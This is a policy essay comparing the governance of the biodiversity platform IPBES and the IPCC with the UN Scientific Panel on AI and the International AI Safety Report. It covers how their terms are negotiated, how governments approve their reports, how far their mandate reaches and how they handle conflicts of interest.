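The Millennium Assessment had popularized the term "ecosystem services" for the benefits people get from ecosystems, such as food, clean water and recreation. Ecologists and economists liked the term because it let them explain, and sometimes price, what a city would lose if it drained a wetland, while others disliked it for much the same reason. When governments negotiated the platform's conceptual framework, Bolivia objected to treating nature as a provider of services and pressed for the idea of Mother Earth. The framework the plenary adopted in Antalya, Turkey, in December 2013 put both vocabularies in one diagram under the broader heading "nature's benefits to people". Díaz, Demissew and colleagues (2015) compared it to the Rosetta Stone because it was meant to let readers translate between world views.

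"Benefits" later became "contributions", partly because nature also brings disease and crop pests. Díaz, Pascual and colleagues (2018) defended the change in *Assessing Nature's Contributions to People*, a short article in *Science*. They defined the contributions as everything, good and bad, that living nature adds to people's quality of life. They said the idea built on the concept of ecosystem services but differed from it in two main ways. The Millennium Assessment had put culture in a separate category, "cultural services", whereas they thought culture shaped all links between people and nature. Food, for instance, provides calories, but a particular fish or grain may also be central to a community's identity. They also wanted a larger role for Indigenous and local knowledge. They argued that research on ecosystem services had come mainly from ecology and economics and had largely failed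 to engage other disciplines.

The new scheme's 18 categories gave authors a common list for comparing regions, which Díaz and colleagues called the generalizing perspective. The categories fell into three overlapping groups (regulating, material and non-material), so one item could belong to more than one group. Under the context-specific perspective, authors could instead use a community's own categories, even if those did not fit the list.

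Many researchers on ecosystem services were annoyed. Braat (2018), who edited the field's main journal, published an editorial whose title gave "five reasons" why that journal would not have accepted the article. De Groot, Costanza and colleagues (2018) replied to *Science* with *Ecosystem Services Are Nature's Contributions to People*. The critics said that their field had studied culture, social values and local knowledge for years and that Díaz and colleagues had caricatured it. Governments had also just begun to put ecosystem services into laws, maps and national accounts, and the critics objected that a second term for much the same thing might confuse those governments or give them a reason to stop.

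*Disentangling "Ecosystem Services" and "Nature's Contributions to People"* (Kadykalo and colleagues, 2019) checked the claims of novelty against the older literature. The critics were right about much of this, since research on ecosystem services already dealt with culture, social science, local knowledge and nature's harmful effects. The new approach differed mostly in giving more room to other world views and to context, and in using looser categories and more inclusive language. So the scientific gain was smaller than Díaz and colleagues had suggested. The political gain may have been larger, because a government that rejected the language of services could now accept a report without giving up its objection.

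Neither side won outright. The platform still has "ecosystem services" in its name, but its authors use "nature's contributions to people". Governments used both terms in the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, the 2022 agreement to halt and reverse the loss of nature by 2030. One of its goals concerns "nature's contributions to people, including ecosystem functions and services". The question came up again in February 2026, when a delegate asked for terms consistent with those in other UN processes and gave nature's contributions as the example.

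### New reports and the departure of the United States

The plenary in Windhoek, Namibia, in December 2024 had two large assessments to approve. The "nexus" assessment covered the links between biodiversity, water, food and health, and the "transformative change" assessment covered why societies keep destroying nature and what it would take to change course. The plenary approved both summaries, but participants called the session harder than any before it. At the next session, in Manchester in February 2026, the plenary considered only one report, on business and biodiversity, which was the platform's first fast-track assessment.

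On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the United States to leave 66 international organizations, titled *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026). The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian lists IPBES and the IPCC among them. In a statement that Maine Environmental News (2026) republished, IPBES called the news "deeply disappointing" and noted that the United States was a founding member whose experts had been among the platform's most engaged contributors.

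In Manchester, the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked what the United States' order to withdraw meant in law. The executive secretary, Luthando Dziba, replied on 3 February that only an informal announcement had arrived and that a formal one should follow. The secretariat's legal adviser explained that no treaty binds the members, so a simple notification would be enough. The United States had not formally left by that date, but the other members already spoke of its exit as a loss.

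The platform's immediate problem was money. Its chair, David Obura, acknowledged the gap left by the US withdrawal and said the platform needed to raise another $2.5 million a year to cover its budget. France announced an extra €300,000 and Japan pledged $200,000. Britain, which had given £1.3 million in 2025, pledged £500,000 for 2026. The plenary noted "with concern" how few members contribute at all. It also put off choosing the topic of a new assessment, partly for financial reasons, though many delegations wanted one on pollution.

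Meanwhile, membership grew. Malta, Cyprus, Rwanda, Iceland and Poland had joined since the previous session, and Slovenia joined during the meeting, so all 27 European Union states were now members. The plenary elected a new expert panel without trouble and approved the business report. So the departure of one powerful member did not stop the platform from working, at least in the first weeks. It is too early to know how the loss of American money and expertise will affect the second *Global Assessment*, due in 2028.

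### How much influence it has had

The best evidence of influence comes from the biodiversity convention, the treaty whose members are the platform's most important readers. After the pollination report, the Netherlands and other countries formed a coalition in late 2016 to protect pollinators. The business report originated in a 2018 decision by the convention's parties, so its authors knew it was wanted. The Kunming-Montreal framework cites the *Global Assessment* at the start as evidence that nature is deteriorating at unprecedented rates, repeats its estimate of species at risk and adopts its vocabulary.

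A citation shows that negotiators found a report useful, but it doesn't show that the report made their agreement stronger. According to Compagnon and Cramer, the 2 °C warming limit often credited to the IPCC was a political target that the IPCC never recommended, and it dates from a 1996 decision of the European Council. In their view, the IPCC established a shared understanding of the problem but shaped policy significantly in only a few places, such as the European Union and Norway. It affected other governments mainly through the press and public opinion, and it offered little at the national and local levels, where officials make most decisions. The biodiversity platform has the same weakness. In 2026, the African Group complained that the examples and policy options in the business report did not reflect the realities of African businesses, and Latin American and Caribbean governments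 asked for shorter summaries in simpler language.

Governments can also approve a report and then refuse to endorse it when its findings have implications for trade and economic policy. In October 2025, the convention's scientific advisory body discussed two assessments that the platform's members had approved ten months earlier. *CBD* (Lim, 2025), an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes overwhelming support for the reports, including from African countries. But Argentina, Brazil and Russia, later joined by India, would not "welcome" them and wanted only to "take note" of them. Argentina called the reports unbalanced and too prescriptive, Brazil worried that other countries would use them to justify trade restrictions, and Russia wanted a more diverse group of authors. Lim considers some of these concerns valid. A small negotiating group could not resolve them, and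 the talks ran out of time with three of ten paragraphs agreed.

The convention's next full conference, in Yerevan in October 2026, showed that countries can accept evidence without fully acting on it. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries completed their first review of progress under the Kunming-Montreal framework and noted with deep concern that they would miss its goal for 2030 unless they sped up. The head of the convention's secretariat had expected the platform's assessments to inform this review. But according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026), an analysis from a German political foundation, the review relied largely on a different report, about countries' actions. The final text called for more action on the underlying causes of biodiversity loss, the subject of the transformative change assessment. However, negotiators deleted proposed wording on reforming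 economic and financial systems and on harmful subsidies.

The platform has limited means of measuring its effect. Its members did not ask for a full set of indicators of performance and impact until February 2026. Over the next two years they will count, among other things, new policies that explicitly refer to an assessment, and will survey officials on whether the reports give them options they can use. The survey is probably the better measure, because a government can add a reference to a law it had already written.

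### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson is to secure readers for a report before writing begins. A treaty body requests the platform's reports, debates them and then negotiates targets, yet the platform still struggles to get governments to use its work. The UN Panel's readers at the Global Dialogue have no comparable agreed targets to measure themselves against. The Panel would do well to find regulators or ministries that will ask it a specific question and commit to a public reply. It will also need people who can explain findings to officials in countries with few AI specialists. The platform's founders recognized the need for this work in 2010, but later plenaries never funded it generously.

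An AI body could use some of the platform's procedures for Indigenous and local knowledge. Nurses, teachers, content moderators and speakers of languages that models handle badly may notice failures long before a researcher publishes on them. The body could involve them in setting questions, let them check how authors use their accounts and tell them the outcome. These procedures would not be enough for companies. Consent rules protect communities that have often lost control of their knowledge to more powerful outsiders. With a frontier developer, the developer is the powerful party, and a right to refuse would let it withhold the test results that an assessment most needs.

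The dispute over terms suggests that an AI body should be somewhat cautious about introducing new vocabulary. AI researchers already disagree about words such as "safety", "agent" and "general-purpose", and a new term may win over some governments while alienating specialists who have built their work on the old one. If the body needs a new term, it should publish a translation into the old ones at the same time. The biodiversity framework did roughly this in 2013, and the dispute began five years later over claims that the new concept was better.

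An AI body could find it harder than the biodiversity platform did to manage without the United States. When a country leaves a biodiversity body, its scientists' papers are still in the journals, and other scientists can still visit many of its ecosystems. But most of the leading AI developers are American, and much of what they know about their models is never published in journals. An AI body that lost American cooperation might therefore lose access to evidence as well as money, and pledges from France or Japan could not replace that evidence. It should avoid depending on the same government for both its budget and its access to companies.

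The comparison with AI fails most clearly on pace. Negotiators in 2022 could rely on an assessment from 2019 because the causes of biodiversity loss had changed little in three years. An account of AI capabilities from 2023 would have been nearly useless to negotiators in 2026. Some parts of an AI assessment age more slowly, such as an analysis of how companies report accidents or which kinds of tests tend to mislead. An AI body could use the platform's slow, inclusive methods for those subjects and find another way to handle the rest.

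## Deciding the mandate, the scope and the role of governments

Governments choose the biodiversity platform's topics and approve its summaries. Negotiators considered a similar arrangement for the UN Panel on AI but dropped it. Governments could nominate advisers for the International AI Safety Report, but the chair and writers made the decisions.

| | Governments approve the summary (IPCC, IPBES) | Governments appoint and receive (UN Panel) | Government nominees advise (International AI Safety Report) |
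|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions? | Governments, by approving an outline that experts have drafted | The members, within a mandate from the General Assembly | The chair and writers, within the remit that followed the Bletchley summit |
| Who can change the text? | Governments can change the summary, if the authors accept that the chapters support the change | The members | The chair and writers |
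| Who has to accept the findings? | Every government has agreed to the summary's wording, though none has to act on it | Nobody, and the members themselves claim only a "broad consensus" | Nobody |

### How each design works

Governments take part in nearly every stage of an IPCC report and elect the experts who lead it. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) explains their role for the founders of a planned panel on drug-resistant infections.

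The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI choose what to write about. Its co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to "hear views", and governments can use those meetings to influence the agenda. On 19 June 2026, the European Union suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs in its *EU Statement* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Two of them, the environment and children, were among the briefs that the Panel announced twelve days later, though this may be a coincidence because both are obvious subjects. The Panel also wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", but no rule explains how governments would set a task or whether the members could refuse it.

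The UK alone started the Safety Report, commissioning Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the 2023 summit, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. An interim version came out in May 2024. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the first full edition, of January 2025, as the work of 96 experts, endorsed by 30 nations. Many of the advisers whom governments nominated are officials. A UK government list includes the chief scientific adviser of its own science department, a US deputy general counsel and a director general from Türkiye's industry ministry. Since the chair may decline their advice, a government that dislikes the result can withhold its support but cannot delay publication. This makes the design quick to set up, but readers have to put a lot of trust in one chair.

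### Approving a summary line by line

Before an IPCC approval session, governments send comments on the final draft and the authors revise it. In the session, the scientists who led the assessment take delegates through the summary sentence by sentence. A delegate may ask for a clearer word, another example or a deletion. The authors say whether the chapters support the new wording, and the sentence passes once no government objects. Delegates discuss difficult passages in smaller groups. If they still cannot agree, the passage may become vaguer or be removed.

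Hughes has studied the IPCC since 2008, through more than 40 interviews and by watching governments approve two reports in 2022. Hughes and colleagues report that these negotiations among governments have led to rewording and the removal of whole sections, and that accounts of the manoeuvring have reached the press. This does not show how often governments weaken a finding, since a reworded sentence may also be clearer or more accurate. A body that uses this procedure could show how often that happens by publishing the draft beside the approved version, with a reason for each change.

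Line-by-line approval by governments could make an AI report vaguer. The UN Panel's summary names the United States and China as home to almost all developers of leading general-purpose models. If governments had had to approve each line, either country could have insisted on replacing the names with "a small number of countries". The sentence would still have been true, but less useful to a minister who wants to know whose cooperation matters.

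Defenders of the procedure value its effect on governments. Hughes and colleagues argue that those who must act on an assessment need to take part in making it. Delegates who argue over a sentence all night learn what it means and take that knowledge home. They also find it harder to dispute the finding later in emissions negotiations. Hughes and colleagues accept that this brings politics into the assessment, but they point to safeguards such as a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors.

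Approving an assessment does not guarantee that a government will support it later. Some governments that approved two biodiversity assessments in December 2024 refused to "welcome" them in treaty talks ten months later. Approval may also reflect existing agreement rather than create it, because governments readily approve findings they are already prepared to accept.

### How the UN Panel got its terms

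Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the Panel in 2025. In February the Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of 134 developing countries, asked for a governance model "akin to the IPCC". Governments would form a plenary and elect a bureau, and independent scientists would staff the working groups. The bloc also wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where research was missing, particularly on developing countries. In March the Group of 77 rejected a separate selection committee because it wanted governments to elect the bureau themselves.

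Richer countries put independence first. Oweke, who represented the developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke describes the developing countries' request as a "tenuous link" between governments and the Panel. That is much milder than the plenary in their statements of early 2025, so either they softened their position during the talks or Oweke is being diplomatic. Both sides agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies.

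The drafts moved back and forth between these positions. In the first, of 19 March, the UN Secretary-General would have chosen a committee of 20 experts, and the General Assembly would have elected a second committee of 40 to contribute to the reports, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested developing this into a council of 40 member states alongside an expert committee. A May version went further towards the developing countries' position, with a "Plenary on AI" that would have met twice a year, given input to the Panel and elected half of the committee that appointed the Panel's members (CADE, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*).

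CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that the plenary and the appointment committee were both dropped on 4 June. The Secretary-General would now propose 40 names after an open call, and the Assembly would appoint them. The July draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), did not mention nominations by governments. The final text requires "due consideration" of them, so the developing countries recovered one small point.

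The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), as resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the EU welcomed the consensus, while the Group of 77 warned others not to mistake the group's own "considerable flexibility" for giving up its priorities. The United States demanded a vote on a different resolution at the same meeting but did not demand one on this text.

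The United States objected six months later, asking for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of one Russian appointee. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not register a position. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer.

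The US delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and urged it not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The Panel has no power to regulate, so that part of the objection is weak. But the United States objected before the Panel had published anything, so it was not reacting to findings it disliked. One advantage of the design is that members serve in a personal capacity, so two of the 40 can be Americans even though their government objects to the Panel. In a body run by a plenary of governments, American experts could still write chapters, but the US government, which has the most influence over frontier developers, would either be absent or have a veto.

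The resolution contains no rules of procedure and does not specify who should write them. In the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides how authors prepare reports and what happens when they disagree. According to Oweke, the rules were left out for expediency, because governments could not agree on a longer set of principles. After the February vote, the UK asked the Panel's members to "agree between themselves" how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided. In June the EU was still asking how the Panel settled scientific disagreements. The preliminary report of July mentions a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, but gives no procedure for resolving a disputed sentence. A week later, researchers proposed procedures for the Panel in Tech Policy Press.

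This is the easiest of the Panel's weaknesses to fix, because its members don't need anyone's permission. They could publish a few pages explaining who drafts, who reviews, how many members must agree and how members can record their dissent in a footnote. Doing so before the first report would have been better, because any rule adopted now may look like a response to a particular dispute.

### The secretariat governments wanted and the one they got

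Staff can shape a report without formal power over it, by summarizing the literature, drafting paragraphs or deciding which comments reach the authors. According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics. They knew that UN agencies compete for mandates and donors' money, and that an agency might favour findings that gave it more to do. They were also unwilling to put the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in charge. The first draft of the resolution named that office, along with the UN's telecommunications and education agencies. In June negotiators removed the names, and the resolution calls for support from across the UN system "within existing resources".

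The office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The United Nations describes the role as "enabling" and says that staff do not direct the scientific work, but its description includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which goes beyond logistics. The preliminary report lists nine "rapporteurs" from five UN bodies but doesn't describe what they did. It also lists three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting. They answer to the Panel on content and to their university on administrative matters.

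Nothing suggests that any of these people changed a finding, but one passage shows why governments worried. The report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The members may well have judged this option on its merits, but a sceptical reader will notice that UN staff supported the work and that the UN would gain from the proposal.

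The IPCC separates administration from work on its reports. Its central secretariat of 15 people organizes meetings and handles money, but has no direct part in producing reports. Each working group has a technical unit of five to ten people that supports the scientists who lead the group. The UN Panel has a similar arrangement for its three drafters, and extending it to everyone who handles the text would be sensible.

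### Would governments ignore a panel they do not control?

Oweke argues that governments give legitimacy to institutions that respond to their priorities, and that complete isolation from governments can make findings irrelevant. The history of the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, which treaty governments largely ignored, supports this. A ministry also has less reason to assign staff to a report if it had no part in choosing the questions.

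The reply is that governments with power over the text will soften or block it. Oweke acknowledges this risk, and notes that IPCC approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The danger is probably greater in AI. The UN Panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. If every government had to agree to every sentence, either country could block findings about its own companies. One of them already objects to the Panel's existence, and would probably rather have a veto than commit to the findings.

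Neither argument settles the design, because one concerns setting the questions and the other concerns approving the report. The problem with the 1995 assessment was its questions, which editing the summary would not have fixed. Governments soften reports at the end, when they can see which sentences will embarrass them. An AI body can therefore give governments a large role in setting the questions and no role in approving the answers. It could invite them to submit questions, publish the list with its reasons for accepting or refusing each one, and ask the governments concerned for a written response to the report. Governments would then lose the sense of ownership that comes from approving a report. That is a real drawback, and probably a larger one for countries with few AI specialists, whose officials would learn most from the approval sessions.

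The UN Panel is also less insulated from governments than it looks. The Assembly can decide whether to continue the Panel's terms at a review due in 2027, within months of its second annual report. Members who want the Panel to survive may soften the report's wording even if no government asks them to.

### Risks, benefits and military uses

Developing countries pressed for the UN Panel to cover opportunities as well as risks. In February 2025, the Group of 77 suggested five topics under opportunities, two under governance and one under risks, "potential risks of emerging systems". Richer countries have changed their emphasis over time. Bommasani notes that the US vice president spoke of "the full spectrum of AI risk" at the 2023 summit, while the next vice president told the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity. A body with both in its mandate is less exposed to such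 changes, although the UN Panel's wider scope did not gain US support in February 2026.

Benefits and risks often bear on the same decision. The UN Panel reports that health workers in poorer places use AI tools in local languages to give better care. It also reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry considering such a tool needs both findings, and a report on risks alone would include only the second.

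A broad scope leaves less room for depth. The Panel's first report has findings in seven domains, from farming to child safety, and often gives a subject only a paragraph or two. A broad scope also requires someone to decide what counts as a benefit. A critic in Tech Policy Press argues that such decisions reflect political assumptions, and that the UN has long treated the adoption of AI as a condition of development. A body can limit both problems by focusing each report on a decision, such as whether to use AI translation in clinics, and considering everything relevant to it.

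Military AI is outside the Panel's scope. In the United Nations draft of June 2025, the exclusion applied only to the resolution itself. The July draft extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept this wording. The Panel therefore left out autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. The exclusion probably made the resolution easier to adopt, since few governments want an international body to study their weapons.

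The exclusion of military uses is difficult to apply to general-purpose models. The Panel may study a case in which criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, but not one in which an army does the same with the same model. It can still assess the model's capabilities, because they don't depend on who uses it. But it cannot give an overall judgement of AI risk, and readers who take its silence on military uses as reassurance will be misled. The Panel put the exclusion in its own section, which helps, but that section comes near the end of the report.

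### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

The IPCC could initially give policy advice, and its original mandate included recommendations and possible elements of a climate convention. After its first report, in 1990, governments moved the work on policy responses to a separate negotiating committee and left the IPCC to supply scientific and technical advice. Negotiators on the UN Panel added the word "non-prescriptive" in a June 2025 draft that also removed the plenary.

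In practice, whether a finding is relevant to policy or prescribes it depends on how authors phrase it. "Outside testers found twice as many dangerous flaws as the developers did" would be relevant to policy, while "Governments should require outside testing" would be a prescription. A conditional statement falls between the two, such as "If a government wants to find more flaws before release, the evidence favours outside testing, at a certain cost." Authors can write this without deciding whether the government should want to find more flaws.

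The UN Panel does not always keep to this. Its report calls for "more sustained processes" of dialogue and describes a balanced approach to governance as combining binding law with voluntary measures. "Balanced" is a value judgement, even if many readers would share it, and the report also finds that hardly anyone has measured whether these instruments work. The EU asked in June how the Panel would stay within its mandate when reporting a finding that clearly points to a needed response. Conditional findings are the best answer available, provided they cover several aims and not only the one the authors share.

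### How a definition can decide the answer

A body that assesses AI has to define it, and its definition affects which evidence it looks for. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the Panel's definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored the second in its AI Act of 2024. The Panel's definition has neither phrase and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this wording leaves out the people who build the systems, and that policies based on the Panel's report will overlook their responsibility.

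Suppose a chatbot keeps a lonely teenager talking for hours. Authors who define AI as something that learns and acts will look for studies of how the chatbot behaves and how teenagers respond. If the definition includes designers, the authors will also ask what the company rewarded in training and whether it tested the product on young people. Evidence about the chatbot and its users tends to lead to advice for parents, while evidence about the company's choices tends to lead to duties for companies.

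Salvaggio is right about the wording but probably overstates its effect. In a sentence that Salvaggio quotes with approval, the same report attributes harm from AI's influence on people mainly to "design and deployment decisions". It also recommends evaluating the whole deployed system, including its users. Salvaggio traces the definition to Bengio's concern with systems that act in ways their designers did not expect. This is harder to accept, because the OECD had removed human objectives from its definition three years earlier and the Panel has 39 members besides Bengio.

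Salvaggio's more important point for users of the report is that the harms in it come mostly from language models and the benefits from other kinds of AI. The Panel's summary largely supports this. The benefits it lists include AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and software that helps radiologists detect breast cancer. The harms include chatbots that flatter users and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Anyone who weighs these benefits against these harms is comparing different technologies. The Panel describes general-purpose models as its main topic, but a government that restricted them would not lose AlphaFold. The Panel could fix this problem by naming the type of system in every finding.

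### One body or several

Oweke warns that if the UN Panel fails to command authority, no other institution has the same combination of scope, representation and standing. This is a reason to get the Panel right, but also to have a second body in case it fails. The Assembly could end the Panel's mandate in 2027, while the Safety Report depends on the continued interest of the governments that support it, so a single political decision is unlikely to end both.

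Having several bodies, however, may divide the authority that a single one would have. Bommasani, writing before the Panel was formed, distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesizing it and forming a consensus. Parallel work is useful for the first two, since a second team may catch the first team's mistakes, but it can harm consensus, because the aim is one collective view and rival efforts split the experts. Bommasani considers the Safety Report the best synthesis available and would leave consensus to NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. NeurIPS can assemble the experts, but it relies heavily on industry funding, as Bommasani acknowledges, and governments that wanted a plenary would be unlikely to accept a conference instead.

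Two bodies with different tasks seem better than either one body or two rivals. The Safety Report could concentrate on technical evidence about the most capable models. The UN Panel could start from that evidence, add an assessment of AI's benefits and its effects in different regions, and explain every point where it disagrees with the Safety Report. The two are currently too closely connected to check each other. Besides Bengio, they share Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat and appears on the UK government's list of advisers to the Safety Report. If they keep the same leaders, they should at least send their drafts to different reviewers.

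## Choosing members and funders and handling conflicts of interest

Many of the people who best understand the most capable AI models work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or take research money from them. An assessment body that excludes these people loses their knowledge of how developers train and test models, but including them gives readers a reason to doubt its conclusions about those companies. United Nations University (2025) advises such bodies to include private-sector insights "in ways that preserve integrity", though such ways are hard to find.

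Governments have tried both excluding and admitting people who work for AI companies. The European Union's scientific panel, which helps to enforce the AI Act, excludes anyone who works for a provider of AI systems or has a contract with one. The UN Panel includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The EU has a particular reason to be strict. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a paper from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warns that companies could successfully challenge decisions in court if the experts behind them were not impartial. The UN Panel makes no binding decisions, so its main risk is losing readers' trust.

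The council also argues that AI companies have funded think tanks and academic research for so long that the EU cannot "actively manage" the resulting conflicts. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) asked for a panel without even the appearance of a conflict. But if industry money has spread that far, banning company employees removes only the most visible ties, and banning everyone with industry funding might leave too few specialists. Even a strict body therefore needs rules for the ties that remain.

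### The pesticide makers' scientists

The biodiversity platform, IPBES, faced this problem in its first assessment, on pollination. In 2014 it named 62 experts to write the report, including two who worked for the agrochemical companies Syngenta and Bayer. Both companies sold neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that many scientists suspected of killing bees. The experts would have to judge the evidence on those products.

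Hochkirch, McGowan and Van Der Sluijs (2014) made the protest public that December in a letter to *Nature*, *Publishing: Biodiversity reports need author rules*. The platform argued that relevant experts and peer review would guard against bias and conflicts of interest, according to a summary by IISD, an institute that reports on environmental talks. Anne Larigauderie, who then ran the platform's secretariat, answered the critics in a letter to *Nature* on 15 January 2015, *Pollinator assessment* (Larigauderie, 2015).

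The platform's member governments were meeting in Bonn that week and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy before they left (IISD, *3rd Session of the IPBES Plenary*, 2015). The protest probably did not prompt the policy, because IPBES's *Draft conflict of interest policy and procedures* dates from December 2012 and an interim version already applied. But the platform had chosen who would write a report on a commercially sensitive subject before its members had agreed on permanent rules, so critics could treat the two appointments as a test of the platform's honesty.

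IPBES's *Conflict of interest policy and implementation procedures* covers the scientific committee, each report's co-chairs, lead authors and review editors, and the professional staff of the units that support them. Staff of the central secretariat come under the ethics rules of their employer, the UN Environment Programme. Covering staff is sensible because they can also shape a report.

The finished 2016 report was critical of the companies' products. NeFo, a German forum for biodiversity research, listed insecticides such as neonicotinoids among the pressures on pollinators, along with loss of habitat and food, and said researchers had now shown the harm in the field for the first time. The report's summary also described the evidence of effects on managed honeybee colonies as conflicting.

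So the two industry scientists did not keep an unwelcome finding out of the report. It is harder to tell whether they influenced it in smaller ways, because there is no version written without them to compare it with. The caveat about honeybees may match the studies exactly, but a beekeeper who distrusts Bayer cannot tell that from the text. Peer review can make a report more accurate without removing this suspicion.

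The choice of authors also affected the report in a way that declarations of interest would not have revealed. IDDRI, a French policy institute, criticized the report's "blindspots" on the underlying causes of biodiversity loss, which social scientists study. An AI body with too few economists or teachers could have the same problem.

### Interests and opinions

A person has a conflict of interest if they, or someone close to them, could gain or lose from what the assessment finds. This is different from having an opinion or a bias. An ecologist employed by Bayer, which sells neonicotinoids, has a conflict even if they have no firm opinion on whether these insecticides kill bees. An ecologist who has argued for years that they do may be biased, but does not earn more if the report reaches the same conclusion.

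A body can deal with opinions by choosing authors who disagree and requiring them to justify their conclusions. It could not exclude everyone with an opinion, because people who have studied a subject for twenty years usually have one. Balancing authors against each other works less well for conflicts of interest. If a Google employee and a Microsoft employee write a chapter together, each may notice if the other favours their own company, but both employers would gain from a conclusion that companies can test their own models.

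The distinction between conflict of interest and bias has limits. A scientist who has built a career on a theory has something to lose if it fails, and a campaign group may raise more money after an alarming report. Readers may not care about the difference either. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for studies by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report even if the panel is competent. A body should therefore explain both how it balanced opinions and how it handled conflicts.

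### What a conflict policy has to settle

The policy must first specify what people have to declare. The IPCC (2024) asks about jobs, consulting, investments, intellectual property and private research support, but only where these are "significant and relevant". Experts must also report the significant interests of anyone with whom they share substantial business, though the IPCC notes that not every such association is a conflict. A threshold is useful because many professors own a little of every large technology company through a pension fund, and a policy that treated them all as conflicted would not distinguish serious conflicts from trivial ones.

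Bodies differ on who can see members' declarations of interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, compare three. The European Medicines Agency puts each member's form in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Confidentiality may persuade people to declare more, and it keeps their finances private. But outsiders then have to trust the committee, and few AI companies or governments would trust one they had not chosen. Publishing the name of the company, the type of interest and a rough value would be a reasonable compromise.

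A small committee with at least one outsider should then judge whether a declared interest matters for a particular task. Members should not judge themselves, and the chair is a poor choice because the chair needs the members' cooperation and may have interests of their own. The committee needs the outline of the report as well as the declaration forms, since shares in a chip maker matter for a chapter on computing power but hardly at all for one on translation.

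The policy also has to specify what happens once an interest is known. For a minor interest, publication may be enough. A member with a larger one can recuse themselves from a passage, meaning they take no part in discussing it or deciding on it. A company employee may be more useful in a non-author role, supplying data and answering technical questions while others interpret the answers. Removal is for people who hide an interest, or whose interests affect so much of the report that they could do little work on it.

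Geneva Environment Network's *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2023) shows that governments planning a scientific panel on chemicals wrote into its mandate that it should be able to handle conflicts of interest and protect commercially sensitive information. It also shows that officials had drafted a section on conflicts while the panel was still under negotiation.

### How the UN Panel got its members

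Between 25 September and 31 October 2025, the United Nations received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for the 40 places on its AI panel. The founding resolution allowed at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation and barred UN employees. The Secretary-General had to weigh expertise, mix of disciplines, geography and gender. The final list had 19 women and 21 men.

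According to Inquirer, Secretary-General António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates independently: its telecommunications agency, its digital office, and its education and science agency, UNESCO. A US official complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel. The complaint has some basis, because the UN published its criteria but its public account does not explain how the reviewers ranked 2,600 people against them. The same three bodies also supply staff to the Panel's secretariat, who now support experts their own organizations helped to choose.

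Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* confirms the number. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of Salesforce. The limit of two members per affiliation stops one company from dominating the Panel, but twenty companies could still fill it with two members each. Microsoft has also invested heavily in OpenAI, and Google in Anthropic, so job titles understate the members' connections to AI companies.

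Other members have commercial ties outside the United States. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud before moving to a research laboratory. The list does not show whether founders still own shares. Some members have ties to governments, such as Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy.

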